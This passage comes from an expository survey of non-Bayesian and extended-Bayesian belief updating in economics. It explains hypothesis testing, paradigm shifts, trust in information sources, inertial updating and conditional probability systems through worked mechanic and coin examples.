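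If she learns that the coin didn't land on a face, both reserve theories fit equally well. She adopts the edge theory because it has the larger weight, and she gives the thin edge a probability of 1/8. If she learns instead that the coin landed neither on a face nor on the thicker edge, the edge theory's weight is multiplied by only 1/8, the probability it gave this news. The product is 1/24, against 1/6 for the spots theory. She therefore adopts the spots theory and gives the thin edge a probability of zero, although the only extra thing she has learned is that the coin didn't land on the thicker edge.

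In a conditional probability system the theories come in fixed tiers, so removing the thicker edge would have left her certain of the thin one. In hypothesis testing, she may pass over a theory that the news has made unlikely but not ruled out. This seems reasonable if she isn't sure of her reserve theories, since evidence ought to count against them too.

### Agents with sets of priors

Ortoleva extends the model to agents who dislike ambiguity and so have a set of priors instead of one. The second-order prior then assigns weights to whole sets. If the probability of the news is above the threshold under every prior in the agent's current set, she applies Bayes' rule to each of them. Otherwise, she scores each candidate set by multiplying its weight by the lowest probability of the news under any of its priors, and moves to the set with the highest score.

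Suppose the mechanic's working set gives "pump or fuse" probabilities from 0.05 to 0.30, a rival set gives it 0.30 to 0.50, and the sets have weights 0.8 and 0.2. The news counts as a surprise because 0.05 is below her threshold of 0.10. Multiplying each set's weight by its lowest probability gives 0.04 for the working set and 0.06 for the rival, so she switches. The surprise test and the choice of set both use the lowest probability, so a single prior that makes the news unlikely can lead her to abandon a set whose other priors made it likely.

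In *Hypothesis Testing and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ortoleva, 2014), the article on this version, an agent with a threshold of zero updates every prior in her set by Bayes' rule wherever possible. She would therefore still break one of her plans in the urn example with black, red and yellow balls. This version lets her handle surprises, but it doesn't solve the conflict between ambiguity aversion and dynamic consistency.

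### Switching when a rival fits better

In *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021), an agent changes models when a competing model explains the data sufficiently better than her current one, rather than when the data are improbable. She uses one model at a time and has a prior over each model's parameters, which she updates by Bayes' rule. In every period she calculates the Bayes factor, which is the probability of all the data so far under the competing model divided by their probability under the current one. She switches if this ratio exceeds a threshold α, which is greater than 1, and switches back only if it falls below 1/α.

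With a single rival prior μ₁, the two conditions for a switch are easy to compare:

Ortoleva: μ₀(E) ≤ ε and μ₁(E)/μ₀(E) > ρ(μ₀)/ρ(μ₁)

Ba: μ₁(E)/μ₀(E) > α

Ortoleva's agent also compares the two theories, but only after news that her working prior made improbable. Ba's agent has no such condition and no prior over models, so the threshold α replaces the ratio of the weights. The news "pump or fuse" is ten times as probable under the stereo theory, so Ba's agent would switch if α were 5 but not if it were 20. Since the rival theory can't give the news a probability above 1, with a threshold of 20 she never abandons a theory over a single event to which it gave a probability above 0.05.

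The two models differ most when evidence builds up slowly. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and an agent believes that it is fair but keeps the 60% theory as an alternative. Every flip has a probability of 0.5 under the fair-coin theory, so if she applies Ortoleva's threshold of 0.10 to one flip at a time, she will never reconsider. The Bayes factor for the 60% theory, however, tends to grow, and its expected logarithm reaches log 20 after about 150 flips. Ba's agent detects the bias because she remembers all the flips and uses them together to compare the theories.

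The Bayes factor for a set of data does not depend on the order in which the data arrived. The mechanic's factor is 2 after the battery test alone and 1.08 after the starter test alone, but 10 after both, in either order. The order can still affect which theory she ends up using. If α is 20 and the factor climbs to 25 before falling back to 2, she switches to the rival and stays with it. If the same data had arrived in an order that kept the factor below 20, she would have kept her first theory.

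Ba mainly studies which wrong models survive this process forever. In one example, an artist chooses an effort a of 0, 1 or 2 at a cost of a × (a + 0.5), and earns on average (a + talent) × demand. His true talent is 1 and the true demand is 2, so his best effort is 1. He is certain of a wrong value for his talent and tries to infer demand from his sales.

If he thinks his talent is 2, his sales disappoint him and he concludes that demand is low. He therefore works less, which lowers his estimate further, until he makes no effort and believes that demand is 1. He then expects to earn (0 + 2) × 1 = 2, and he does earn (0 + 1) × 2 = 2. His model fits perfectly, so no other model, including the true one, can do better in the long run. If he thinks his talent is 0, he estimates demand at 4 when his effort is 1, so he raises his effort to 2. His estimate then falls to 3, so he lowers his effort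 back to 1. No single level of demand fits all his sales, and he eventually gives up the model however large α is.

Ba shows that the overconfident artist must also start with a prior above 1/α, or 0.05 if α is 20, for the low demand of 1 that he ends up believing in. As long as he makes no effort, the probability of his data under his own model is at least that prior times their probability under the truth. If the prior is above 0.05, the Bayes factor in favour of the truth therefore can't reach 20.

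The artist's payoffs from effort affect which data he sees, and so which model he ends up with. But given the data, they don't affect whether he switches, so Ba's switching rule itself does not depend on the decision problem.

### What sets the threshold

Neither model explains where the threshold comes from. For Ortoleva it is a trait of the agent, who uses it much as a statistician uses a confidence level, and his theorem allows any value below 1. In an earlier version of Ba's paper, *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, a high α may reflect stubbornness, a bias toward the status quo or the cost of changing models. The later version gives the example of universities that base promotions on journal rankings. They may know the rankings are a poor measure but keep using them until an alternative is clearly better, because a new system is expensive to introduce. The later version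 also cites the statisticians Kass and Raftery, who recommend a Bayes factor of 20 as the standard for strong evidence.

If the threshold reflects how hard it is to switch priors, it may well depend on the decision. An investor with her life savings at stake has more reason to re-examine her model than one investing small sums, and she might do so after milder surprises. The two would then hold different beliefs after the same news, even if they started with the same candidate priors and weights. In both models, beliefs are independent of the stakes only if the agent sets her threshold without regard to them.

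### Where rival priors come from

A natural objection to both models is that the agent should have averaged her theories from the start. Ortoleva accepts that the standard approach prescribes this, but gives several reasons why people don't. Estimating a model takes effort, and people may not like to be reminded that they don't know which model is right. They also tend to disregard unlikely possibilities, and they may prefer simple theories, which sometimes predict better because complicated ones overfit. Ba adds that nobody can attach sensible probabilities to every possible view of the world, especially when the views conflict as deeply as the earth-centred and sun-centred models of the heavens.

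These reasons for using few theories assume that the rival theories already exist. Weinstein's example of a coin suggests that often they don't. An agent who is certain that a coin is fair must still expect even odds on the next flip after 100 heads in a row. She can avoid this by spreading her prior over all possible biases. But if she then sees heads and tails alternate for a long time, she will become convinced that the coin is fair and the flips independent, despite the obvious pattern. She could add alternation to her prior, but she would have to do the same for every pattern that might ever change her mind. Weinstein compares this to asking a chess player to fix a complete strategy before the first move.

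If she thinks of the alternating coin only when she sees the pattern, she gave it no weight beforehand. The second-order prior then describes her choices after the fact, and she doesn't actually update it. She also risks inventing a theory to fit the flips, since for any sequence there is a theory that gives it a probability of 1. If the coin is fair, any particular sequence of ten flips has a probability of 1/1024. The invented theory would make the sequence 1,024 times as probable as it is under the true theory, which easily passes a threshold of 20.

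Ba shows that even the true model can fail to survive if the agent can consider unlimited rivals. It can survive if she considers at most a fixed number and α is high enough relative to that number. Ortoleva's second-order prior can give similar protection, because a far-fetched theory should start with a tiny weight. But this works only if the agent sets the weight before she sees the data, or afterwards honestly gives the theory the weight it would have had.

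## Doubting the source of surprising news

Ortoleva's agent responds to surprising news by doubting her own prior, but she could doubt the source instead. Someone who gets a text from an acquaintance asking for money may conclude that a scammer sent it, without changing her mind about how often her acquaintances run into trouble. Noor and Yang model an agent like this, who hears a description of how signals arise, the stated experiment, but isn't sure that it is true.

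### Updating on a mixture of two experiments

The agent also has in mind an alternative experiment, her own theory of how the signal might arise if the description is wrong. She gives the stated experiment a probability τ, her trust in it, and gives the alternative 1 − τ. If L(s) and A(s) are the likelihoods of the signal in state s under the two experiments, her posterior for s is proportional to

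μ(s) × [τ × L(s) + (1 − τ) × A(s)]

This is Bayes' rule applied to a mixture of the two experiments. With τ = 1 she takes the description at face value.

Suppose the mechanic has ruled out the battery and thinks the starter and the pump equally likely. She plugs in a scanner and gets a fault code that, according to the manual, appears in 80% of cars with a failed starter and 20% of cars with a broken pump. But she suspects that the manual is for an older scanner, and that on hers the figures are 20% and 40%. With a trust of 0.9, the likelihoods she uses are 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 for the starter and 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.22 for the pump. Her posterior for the starter is 0.74/0.96, or about 0.77. With full trust it would be 0.8.

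Suppose instead that the manual gives the code a likelihood of 0.04 for the starter and 0.01 for the pump, and that she suspects the scanner as much as before. The code still favours the starter by four to one, so with full trust she would again reach 0.8. But the mixture gives 0.056 for the starter and 0.049 for the pump, so her posterior for the starter is only about 0.53.

Her trust has changed along with her belief about the car. Her posterior is an average of the two beliefs she would reach if she were sure of one experiment or the other, 0.8 for the manual and 1/3 for her alternative. The weight on the manual is her trust after seeing the code:

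τ × P(L) / [τ × P(L) + (1 − τ) × P(A)]

where P(L) and P(A) are the overall probabilities of the code under the two experiments. In the first case P(L) is 0.5 and P(A) is 0.3, so her trust rises from 0.9 to 0.94. In the second case P(L) is only 0.025, and her trust falls to 0.43. Trust rises when the signal was more probable under the stated experiment than under the alternative, and falls when it was less probable.

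Other models with a weight on the source keep that weight the same however odd the message is. Weighted inertial updating does this with its weight on the prior, and Strzalecki's model does it with its weight on the evidence. *Learning with Confidence* (Richardson, 2025) treats the trust a learner places in incoming information as a different concept from probability, one that covers such things as learning rates. Noor and Yang's trust is an ordinary probability, which is why evidence can change it.

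The rule doesn't depend on the agent's decision problem as long as her trust in the source and her alternative don't vary with her own payoffs, though they may well vary with the sender's. A mechanic can reasonably doubt a scanner whose maker also sells starters, whatever she stands to gain.

### Homogeneity

Homogeneity is the axiom that separates this agent from one with complete trust. It requires the posterior after a signal to stay the same if that signal becomes proportionally rarer in every state. Bayes' rule satisfies it because a common factor in the likelihoods cancels when the agent rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

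Noor and Yang's draft of September 2026 illustrates the Homogeneity axiom with text messages. A family member asks for money with probability 2/3 if in need and 1/3 if not. For an acquaintance, the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0001. Either request doubles the odds of need, so someone who starts at even odds and trusts both messages puts the probability of need at 2/3 in each case. Now suppose she gives a probability of 0.001 to a scammer who would send the request whether or not the supposed sender was in need. Her probability of need is still 0.67 for the family member but only 0.52 for the acquaintance, because she now thinks there is just a 13% chance that the acquaintance sent the text. The effect can also go the other way. An unusual text from a sibling who normally phones may suggest an emergency, which also violates Homogeneity.

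Homogeneity has a good defence in some cases. Suppose the mechanic's assistant reads the scanner and passes on the code only if a coin lands heads. The coin has nothing to do with the car, so this halves the likelihood of hearing the code in every state. It also halves the likelihoods under the mechanic's alternative theory, so even a distrustful mechanic would keep the same posterior. She violates the axiom only when a signal's likelihood falls by a larger factor under the stated experiment than under the alternative.

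Noor and Yang start from an expected-utility maximiser and record how she ranks acts before any signal and after each signal from each stated experiment. Apart from Homogeneity, they impose four axioms:

- **Informational sure-thing principle.** Suppose the mechanic would rather bet on the starter than the pump if the code came from scanner A, and also if it came from scanner B. Then she should prefer the starter bet when a coin toss decided which scanner to use and she doesn't know the result.
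- **Independence of irrelevant details.** The odds between the starter and the pump depend only on how likely the code is in those two states. How often it appears with a blown fuse, or how often other codes appear, makes no difference to them.
- **Consistency with the prior.** Adding the same amount to a signal's likelihood in every state makes it less informative, so it should move her posterior toward her prior. If 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.9 and 0.3, a trusting mechanic goes to 0.75 instead of 0.8.
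- **Richness.** Some experiments must move her beliefs, which excludes an agent who never updates.

An agent who satisfies all five conditions uses Bayes' rule to update on the stated experiment. If she satisfies all of them except Homogeneity, she updates on a mixture of the stated experiment and one fixed alternative.

Noor and Yang defend the sure-thing principle with a money pump. Suppose the mechanic holds the starter bet and would keep it whichever scanner produced the code, but prefers the pump bet while she doesn't know which scanner did. A bookmaker can charge her a small fee to swap the starter bet for the pump bet, then reveal the scanner. She will now swap back, which leaves her with her original bet and without the fee.

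Grether's rule satisfies Homogeneity because a common factor raised to a power still cancels, but it can violate the sure-thing principle. The other non-Bayesian rules that Noor and Yang compare also satisfy Homogeneity.

### What the geometry contributes

A signal's likelihood vector is a point in a space with one axis for each state. The clicking noise, for example, is the point (0.5, 0.8, 0.1). If the prior is uniform, a trusting Bayesian adopts the belief where the straight line from the origin through this point meets the triangle of possible beliefs. All points on the same line from the origin lead to the same belief, which is the property called Homogeneity.

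The sure-thing principle requires the posterior after a mixture of two experiments to lie on the segment between the two experiments' posteriors. The mixture's likelihood vector also lies on the segment between their likelihood vectors, so the rule must send straight lines of likelihood vectors to straight lines of posteriors. The fundamental theorem of projective geometry implies that such a map must be a ratio of linear expressions, provided its values don't all lie in one plane. Noor and Yang believe they are the first to use the theorem in economics. They rely on a version published in 2026 that covers bounded sets, because likelihoods can't exceed 1.

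The theorem still allows the agent to misread likelihoods in ways unrelated to trust, such as letting the likelihood for one fault affect her reading of another. Independence of irrelevant details excludes this, and consistency with the prior excludes reading the likelihoods of different states on different scales. She can then only shift every likelihood vector by a fixed amount before drawing the line from the origin. The shift equals (1 − τ)/τ times the alternative's likelihoods. For the mechanic, the shift is (0.022, 0.044), which has little effect on a vector as far from the origin as (0.8, 0.2) but is longer than the vector (0.04, 0.01).

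The axioms lead to this rule only if there are at least four states. With two states, all beliefs lie on one line, so the requirement about lines rules out little. The formula works with any number of states, and one can also read the scanner example as dividing a longer list of faults into two groups.

Choices reveal the shift, but one signal isn't enough to separate trust from the alternative. The mechanic would behave the same way after this code if her trust were 0.95 and the alternative's likelihoods were 0.42 and 0.84. If the observer knows that the alternative's likelihoods for all the codes sum to 1 in each state, the mechanic's responses to the other codes determine which values are right. Noor and Yang prove that if some stated experiment leaves her beliefs at the prior whatever the signal, such an alternative exists and her trust is unique. Otherwise they report the highest trust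 that fits her choices.

### Where the alternative comes from

The single alternative may be an average of several theories, weighted by how much the agent trusts each. It may also come from a suspicion that something garbles the signal. Suppose a scanner has only two readings, and the mechanic thinks there is a 20% chance that a loose cable swaps them a quarter of the time. A scanner with the loose cable is equivalent to one that works as stated half the time and picks a reading at random the other half. Her trust is therefore 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, which is higher than the 0.8 probability she gives to the cable being sound.

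A third possibility is a dishonest sender, who announces the same experiment as an honest one but always reports the signal that suits him. If he wants the mechanic to blame the starter, he will report whichever signal points to the starter. If the announced experiment gives the signals the opposite meaning, he will report the other one. The model is limited here because no single alternative describes him in both cases.

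The theorem also requires a range of stated experiments that the agent finds equally credible, because a claim can affect how much the agent trusts the maker. For example, a maker who claims 99.9% accuracy may be less credible than one who claims 80%. The range of experiments can be very small, since the proof needs only slight variations around one experiment.

### Underreaction and overreaction to surprise

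How the mechanic reacts as the code becomes rarer depends on the kind of alternative she has in mind. The table gives her posterior for the starter. She starts from even odds, and her trust is 0.9 in every column except the second.

| Manual's likelihoods: starter, pump | Full trust | Alternative 0.2, 0.4 | Alternative 0.5, 0.5 | Alternative 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
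| 0.2, 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 0.04, 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| 0.008, 0.002 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

If she suspects that the scanner shows codes at random (0.5, 0.5), then the rarer a code is, the less it moves her from her prior. Noor and Yang prove that an agent underreacts to surprises in this sense, for every stated experiment, exactly when the alternative she suspects is uninformative. Her posterior then always lies between her prior and the Bayesian posterior. In an experiment by Tashfeen Saeed, participants updated less on rarer signals than on more common ones with the same likelihood ratio.

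If she instead suspects that the scanner is more accurate than the manual states and never errs (1, 0), she overreacts, and more so to rarer codes. With two states, this alternative makes her overreact whenever the code favours the starter. With four or more states, no single alternative makes an agent overreact to surprises for every stated experiment. Its likelihoods would have to follow the same pattern across the states as those of every stated experiment. Only a constant vector does, and that produces underreaction.

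In the column for her original suspicion, the last code lowers her probability for the starter below 0.5, although according to the manual it is evidence for the starter. Psychologists call a response in the wrong direction a backfire effect. Her response is reasonable here, because a code this rare is mostly evidence that she has the wrong manual.

### Confirmation bias from distrust

A distrustful agent can also favour what she already believes. Suppose a scanner displays "starter" or "pump" and is right 80% of the time whichever part is faulty, as its manual states. The mechanic has a prior of 0.8 that the fault is in the starter, trusts the scanner to degree 0.5, and suspects that its readings are random.

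| Reading | Posterior for the starter, full trust | Posterior for the starter, trust of 0.5 | Trust after the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Starter" | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| "Pump" | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.39 |

She underreacts to both readings, but much more to the one that contradicts her. She expects the starter to be at fault, so she thinks an accurate scanner would probably show "starter", and seeing "pump" lowers her trust in it. An observer who shares her prior and knows that the manual is right expects her to see "starter" 68% of the time. He expects her posterior to average 0.82, compared with 0.80 if she fully trusted the scanner. By the same reasoning, a colleague with the same trust and the same alternative but a prior of 0.2 would move to 0.18 on average.

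Strong enough priors grow stronger on average whenever the true experiment is more accurate than the alternative in both states, and weaken on average if the alternative is more accurate. If one signal is more common under the true experiment in both states, beliefs drift toward the state that this signal favours. For example, a student who underestimates how generous her adviser is with praise will come to think too well of her own research. Noor and Yang prove that, with two states, two signals and no backfire, there are no other kinds of average drift. The degree of trust affects only the size of the drift.

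This isn't quite the confirmation bias that psychologists describe, because the two mechanics move in the same direction if they see the same reading about the same car. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of capital punishment saw the same mixed evidence about deterrence, and each side became more convinced. Noor and Yang show that a shared alternative can't produce this divergence, because a pair of conflicting signals favours whichever state makes such a pair more probable, whatever the prior.

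The two sides must therefore have different alternatives to the hypothesis that a study is reliable. Suppose each side thinks there is an even chance that any given study would have reached the opposite side's conclusion whatever the truth, and otherwise trusts it to be right 80% of the time. For a supporter, a study that finds deterrence has a probability of 0.4 if deterrence is real and 0.1 if it isn't. One study on each side then has a probability proportional to 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 if deterrence is real and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 if not. A supporter who starts with a probability of 0.8 that deterrence is real rises to 0.91, and an opponent who starts at 0.2 falls to 0.09. This explains the polarisation, but only by assuming that each side already thinks the research is biased against it.

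### Keeping the old theory in play

Noor and Yang's agent never drops a theory, whereas a hypothesis tester uses one at a time. Suppose the hypothesis tester's working theory is the manual, with a weight of 0.9, and the alternative of 0.2 and 0.4 has a weight of 0.1. Her surprise threshold is 0.10. As the code becomes rarer, her belief stays at 0.80 until the code's probability under the manual falls below about 0.033, and then drops at once to 0.33. The distrustful mechanic's belief falls gradually, from 0.77 through 0.70 and 0.53 to 0.39, as in the table.

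So the hypothesis tester violates Homogeneity too, and a violation alone doesn't prove that an agent is a distrustful Bayesian. The sure-thing principle can distinguish the two, because the jump can put a hypothesis tester's posterior after a mixture of two experiments outside the range between her posteriors after each one.

The distrustful agent can also update when the signal was impossible under the stated experiment. She uses her alternative theory, which gives the starter a probability of 1/3. If the signal is impossible under that theory too, Bayes' rule gives her no posterior, as with any other Bayesian. Like the hypothesis tester, she needs to have thought of the alternative theory beforehand.

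The formula covers only one signal, and there are two ways to extend it to more. Suppose the scanner shows the rare code (0.04, 0.01) on two separate tests. If the mechanic thinks that each reading has its own 10% chance of coming from the alternative, she ends with a probability of 0.57 for the starter. If she thinks that the manual is either right for both readings or wrong for both, she ends with 0.25, because the second rare code is further evidence against the manual. The first assumption fits an intermittent fault better, and the second fits a doubtful manual better.

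### Whether the rule is non-Bayesian

An experimenter who compares the mechanic's 0.53 with the 0.8 implied by the manual will record a large departure from Bayes' rule. But the mechanic has applied Bayes' rule correctly to everything she considers possible, including that the manual is wrong. Noor and Yang conclude that doubt about a source is a reason to enlarge the model rather than abandon Bayes' rule.

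Almost any response can be Bayesian if the agent may have her own view of the experiment, as the results on unknown sources showed. Noor and Yang's version is more restrictive because the same degree of trust and the same alternative experiment must account for her responses to a range of stated experiments. If the mechanic's posterior is 0.77 for likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2, and 0.53 for 0.04 and 0.01, the shift in her likelihood vector must be (0.022, 0.044). Her posterior for likelihoods of 0.2 and 0.05 must then be 0.70, which an experimenter can check.

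Another test is to ask what the mechanic expects to believe after the reading. *The Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, by Bohren and Hauser, shows that a Bayesian with a wrong model can be described by an updating rule and a forecast of her own future beliefs, and gives the conditions under which a rule and a forecast correspond to such a model. Take the mechanic with a prior of 0.8 and a trust of 0.5. If she is a distrustful Bayesian, she expects the scanner to show "starter" 59% of the time, and her expected posterior is exactly 0.80. Another mechanic might revise her beliefs identically after each reading but correctly expect "starter" 68% of the time. Her expected posterior would then be 0.82. No Bayesian can expect her own confidence to rise, so distrust can't explain the second mechanic's updating.

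## Why minimal change and paradigm shifts can describe the same choices

An observer can tell a distrustful Bayesian from a hypothesis tester by her choices. When the news is an event, however, no choice can tell a hypothesis tester from an inertial updater, although one of them gives up her old theory and the other moves as little as she can. Dominiak and colleagues prove that three descriptions of an agent are equivalent:

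- She adopts the permitted belief nearest her prior, by some distance of her own.
- She tests her prior against a surprise threshold and, if it fails, adopts the candidate with the largest product of weight and likelihood.
- She maximises expected utility before and after the news, and satisfies consequentialism and dynamic coherence.

### One mechanic, two descriptions

The mechanic with two theories about the car had a working prior of 0.60 for the battery, 0.35 for the starter, 0.04 for the pump and 0.01 for the fuse. She followed Bayes' rule after every test result except the one showing that the battery and the starter both work. That result made her switch theories, and she then put 0.2 on the pump and 0.8 on the fuse.

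We can describe her as an inertial updater by starting from KL divergence with the posterior as its first argument. The Bayesian posterior after an event E is then at a distance of −ln μ(E) from the prior, which is 0.92 for learning that the battery works, 0.43 for the starter and 3.00 for both. We then change the distance of a single belief, (0, 0, 0.2, 0.8), from 3.83 to 2. This makes it the nearest permitted belief when she learns that both parts work. Any other news either rules this belief out or leaves the Bayesian posterior nearer. The altered distance jumps at one point, but by the theorem a continuous and strictly convex distance produces the same posteriors.

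The translation also works in the other direction, from Euclidean projection to paradigm shifts. Under Euclidean projection, the mechanic shares out the lost probability equally among the remaining faults. With three faults and a prior of (0.60, 0.35, 0.05), she would go to (0, 0.65, 0.35) if the battery works, (0.775, 0, 0.225) if the starter works and (0.625, 0.375, 0) if the pump works. A hypothesis tester with a threshold of 0.95 and the following four theories would update in exactly the same way.

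| Theory: battery, starter, pump | Weight | Probability it gave to "the battery works" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 (working prior) | 0.253 | 0.40 | 0.101 |
| 0, 0.65, 0.35 | 0.249 | 1 | 0.249 |
| 0.775, 0, 0.225 | 0.249 | 0.225 | 0.056 |
| 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 0.249 | 0.375 | 0.093 |

The threshold has to be this high because she must reconsider even when she learns that the pump works, which she already thought 95% likely. It is unnatural to describe this mechanic as having a scientific revolution after every test, but the description is consistent with all her choices.

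### How the proof works

The proof treats updating as a consumer choice. In consumer theory, a budget is the set of bundles a shopper can afford, and her purchases reveal which bundles she prefers. In the proof, each event is a budget of permitted beliefs, and the posterior is the belief chosen from it. If the mechanic learns {s2, s3}, her budget is the edge of the triangle between the starter and pump corners, and by adopting one belief on that edge she reveals that it is nearer to her prior than the others.

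Choosing the belief nearest the prior rules out cycles among different posteriors. Suppose she is sure of A₁ after learning A₂. Her posterior after A₂ is then also in the budget for A₁, so her posterior after A₁ must be at least as near to her prior. If she is also sure of A₂ after A₃, and of A₃ after A₁, the distances can't increase around the cycle, so they are all equal. Since each budget has only one nearest belief, the three posteriors must be the same, as dynamic coherence requires.

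The harder step is to construct a distance for an agent whose reactions contain no cycles. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat solved the corresponding problem for shoppers by showing how to build a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Rosa Matzkin extended his result in 1991 to budgets of more general shapes. Dominiak and colleagues need her extension because their budgets are the faces of a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Their distance is Matzkin's utility function with a minus sign. It is always continuous and strictly convex, so an observer who sees only reactions to events can never show that an agent's distance lacks these properties.

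Ortoleva builds his second-order prior from the same comparisons, using the agent's own posteriors as the candidate theories. If she is sure of B after learning A, but would adopt a different belief after learning B itself, then both beliefs give B probability 1, so the one she adopts after B needs the larger weight. He otherwise keeps the weights close together, so that any theory that gave the news a probability below 1 loses to one that gave it probability 1, which is why the weights in the table are nearly equal. Both constructions use a single ranking of the agent's beliefs, and a higher rank means a shorter distance under minimal change and a larger weight under paradigm shifts.

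### How little the theorem requires

As Weinstein observed, dynamic coherence requires nothing of an agent who always gives positive probability to every state in the event she has learned.

With four possible faults, for example, ten different pieces of news leave two or three faults open, and it takes 14 numbers to describe the mechanic's posteriors after all ten. Given her prior, Bayes' rule and Euclidean projection each fix all 14, and a Distorted Bayesian rule leaves at most three free. The general versions of inertial updating and hypothesis testing leave all 14 free. The mechanic could reverse the odds after every test, or choose each posterior at random, and both models would fit her as long as she never gave a remaining fault zero probability.

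The two models therefore predict almost nothing about such an agent until we specify a distance or a second-order prior. An experiment with one prior and one round of news can test a specific distance or second-order prior, but it can't show that people minimise distance rather than change theories.

Varying the prior helps distinguish the particular rules. Suppose the mechanic starts from (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) and puts 0.65 on the starter after the battery test. Euclidean projection predicts this, but so does a power distortion with an exponent of 0.32. If we then persuade her to start from (0.20, 0.60, 0.20), perhaps by showing her repair statistics for a different model of car, projection predicts 0.70 on the starter and the power distortion predicts 0.59. The general inertial model predicts neither number, because it allows the distances for different priors to be unrelated.

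Another possibility is to deliver the news in pieces. An inertial updater who always measures distance from her original prior ends at the same belief regardless of the order of the results, but a hypothesis tester who applies the threshold to each result separately may not. The mechanic with two theories ended with a probability of 0.8 or 0.2 on the pump, depending on which part she tested first. Both predictions depend on assumptions about what the agent remembers, and the equivalence theorem doesn't cover those assumptions.

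The most direct approach is to ask people, before the news arrives, which theories they have in mind and how credible they find each one. The second-order prior then can't be chosen afterward to fit what they do. An experimenter can also supply the theories. In *Weighting Models*, Aina and Schneider (2025) studied how people update when several models could explain the data, and found that the most common rule gives full weight to the model that fits best.

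Statements other than events provide a stricter test of distance minimisation. The budgets for two events overlap only in beliefs that give some state zero probability, unless one event contains the other. Ranges of probabilities overlap much more. If someone always takes the middle of a range, two answers can be enough to show that no distance fits her, even if she never rules out a state. The axioms in *Inertial Updating with General Information* therefore restrict agents on whom dynamic coherence places no restriction.

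### Where the axiom has force

Dynamic coherence restricts an agent only when she rules out states that the news left open. Suppose the mechanic learns that the fuse is fine and becomes sure that the fault is in the starter or the pump, each equally likely. If she had instead learned that the fault was in the starter or the pump, dynamic coherence would require the same even odds. She already believed this after the weaker news, so hearing it shouldn't change her beliefs. This requirement is close to the Stationarity axiom in Zhao's model of comparisons.

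Agents with zeros in their priors are also the ones who need a rule for null events. The best-known is the conditional probability system, an idea that goes back to the mathematician Alfréd Rényi in 1955. It assigns a belief P(· | E) to every event E, with all its probability inside E, and connects these beliefs by a chain rule. For every event F contained in E, and every state s in F,

P(s | E) = P(s | F) × P(F | E)

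If P(F | E) is positive, we can divide by it and recover Bayes' rule. If it is zero, both sides are zero and the equation does not determine P(· | F). An agent who follows the rule therefore updates by Bayes' rule wherever she can, both from her original prior and from any belief she adopts after a surprise.

Dominiak and colleagues prove that every conditional probability system consists of an ordered list of fallback beliefs, which they call ordered surprises. The list starts with the agent's prior. The second belief is the one she would hold if she learned only that a state with zero prior probability had occurred. The list continues in the same way with the states that still have zero probability, until none are left. After any event, she applies Bayes' rule to the earliest belief on the list that gives the event positive probability.

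For the coin, the list starts with the faces, followed by the two edges, with probabilities 7/8 and 1/8, and then the two marked spots. The agent can't skip the edges because of the chain rule. After "no face", the thin edge has probability 1/8, and so does the event "thin edge or marked spot". The thin edge's probability given that event must therefore be 1.

One distance that produces this behaviour numbers the beliefs on the list 0, 1 and 2, and sets

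d(π) = k + 1 − Σ √(μₖ(s) × π(s))

where μₖ is the earliest belief on the list that shares a possible state with π. Without the k, this is the square of the Hellinger distance from μₖ. It is always below 1 when the two beliefs share a state, so any belief that gives some probability to an edge is nearer than all beliefs confined to the spots. Certainty about the thin edge has a distance of 1.65, and the even split between the spots has a distance of 2.

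### From the general models to the conditional probability system

The hypothesis tester with a threshold of zero skipped the edges and turned to the spots on learning "thin edge or marked spot". This breaks the chain rule, since 0 × 1/8 isn't 1/8. She can still be an inertial updater if her distance measure puts certainty about the thin edge further away than the split between the spots.

The axiom of conditional consistency closes this gap. It extends dynamic consistency to plans the agent makes after a surprise. Once she has learned that the coin landed on neither face, she would plan that, if the thick edge was ruled out too, she would bet on the thin edge rather than on a marked spot. Conditional consistency requires her to keep to that plan, but the hypothesis tester doesn't.

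| Model, from most to least general | Axioms besides expected utility and consequentialism | News with positive probability | News with zero probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inertial updating, or hypothesis testing | Dynamic coherence | Any reaction without cycles | Any reaction without cycles |
| Hypothesis testing with a threshold of zero | Dynamic coherence and dynamic consistency | Bayes' rule | Any reaction without cycles |
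| Conditional probability system, or ordered surprises | Conditional consistency | Bayes' rule | Bayes' rule on the first fallback belief that allows the news |

Dominiak and colleagues also propose a version of ordered surprises in which the agent passes over any belief that gave the news a probability at or below a threshold ε. This version is a special case of hypothesis testing that uses a fixed order of theories instead of weights. With a threshold of 0.2, the agent would skip the edge belief after "thin edge or marked spot", as the hypothesis tester did. She would need one more belief at the end of the list, for the case where only the thin edge is left. When the threshold is above zero, she may depart from Bayes' rule even after news to which her prior gave a small positive probability.

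The economists Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel introduced lexicographic probability systems in 1991. These also use an ordered list of beliefs, but the agent consults the whole list from the start and uses each later belief to break ties that the earlier ones leave. Before the toss, she strictly prefers a free ticket that pays if the coin lands on its edge to having no ticket, while an agent with a conditional probability system is indifferent. But she wouldn't give up even the smallest chance of the same prize on heads for that ticket. No expected-utility maximiser has both preferences. The two agents can still have the same beliefs after any given event.

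### The connection with belief revision theory

Belief revision theorists also faced the problem of null events, because they study how people give up things they fully believe. Hansson (2023) points out in *A Basis for AGM Revision in Bayesian Probability Revision* that standard Bayesian revision rules this out, because once a claim has probability 1, no later evidence can lower it.

In the AGM theory, an agent accepts whatever is true in all the states she considers possible, and the theory describes how this set of states should change. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) explains this with a plausibility order. After learning an event, the agent considers possible only the most plausible states in that event. Assigning probabilities to those states extends the model to probabilistic beliefs. For the coin, the faces are the most plausible,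 then the edges, then the marked spots.

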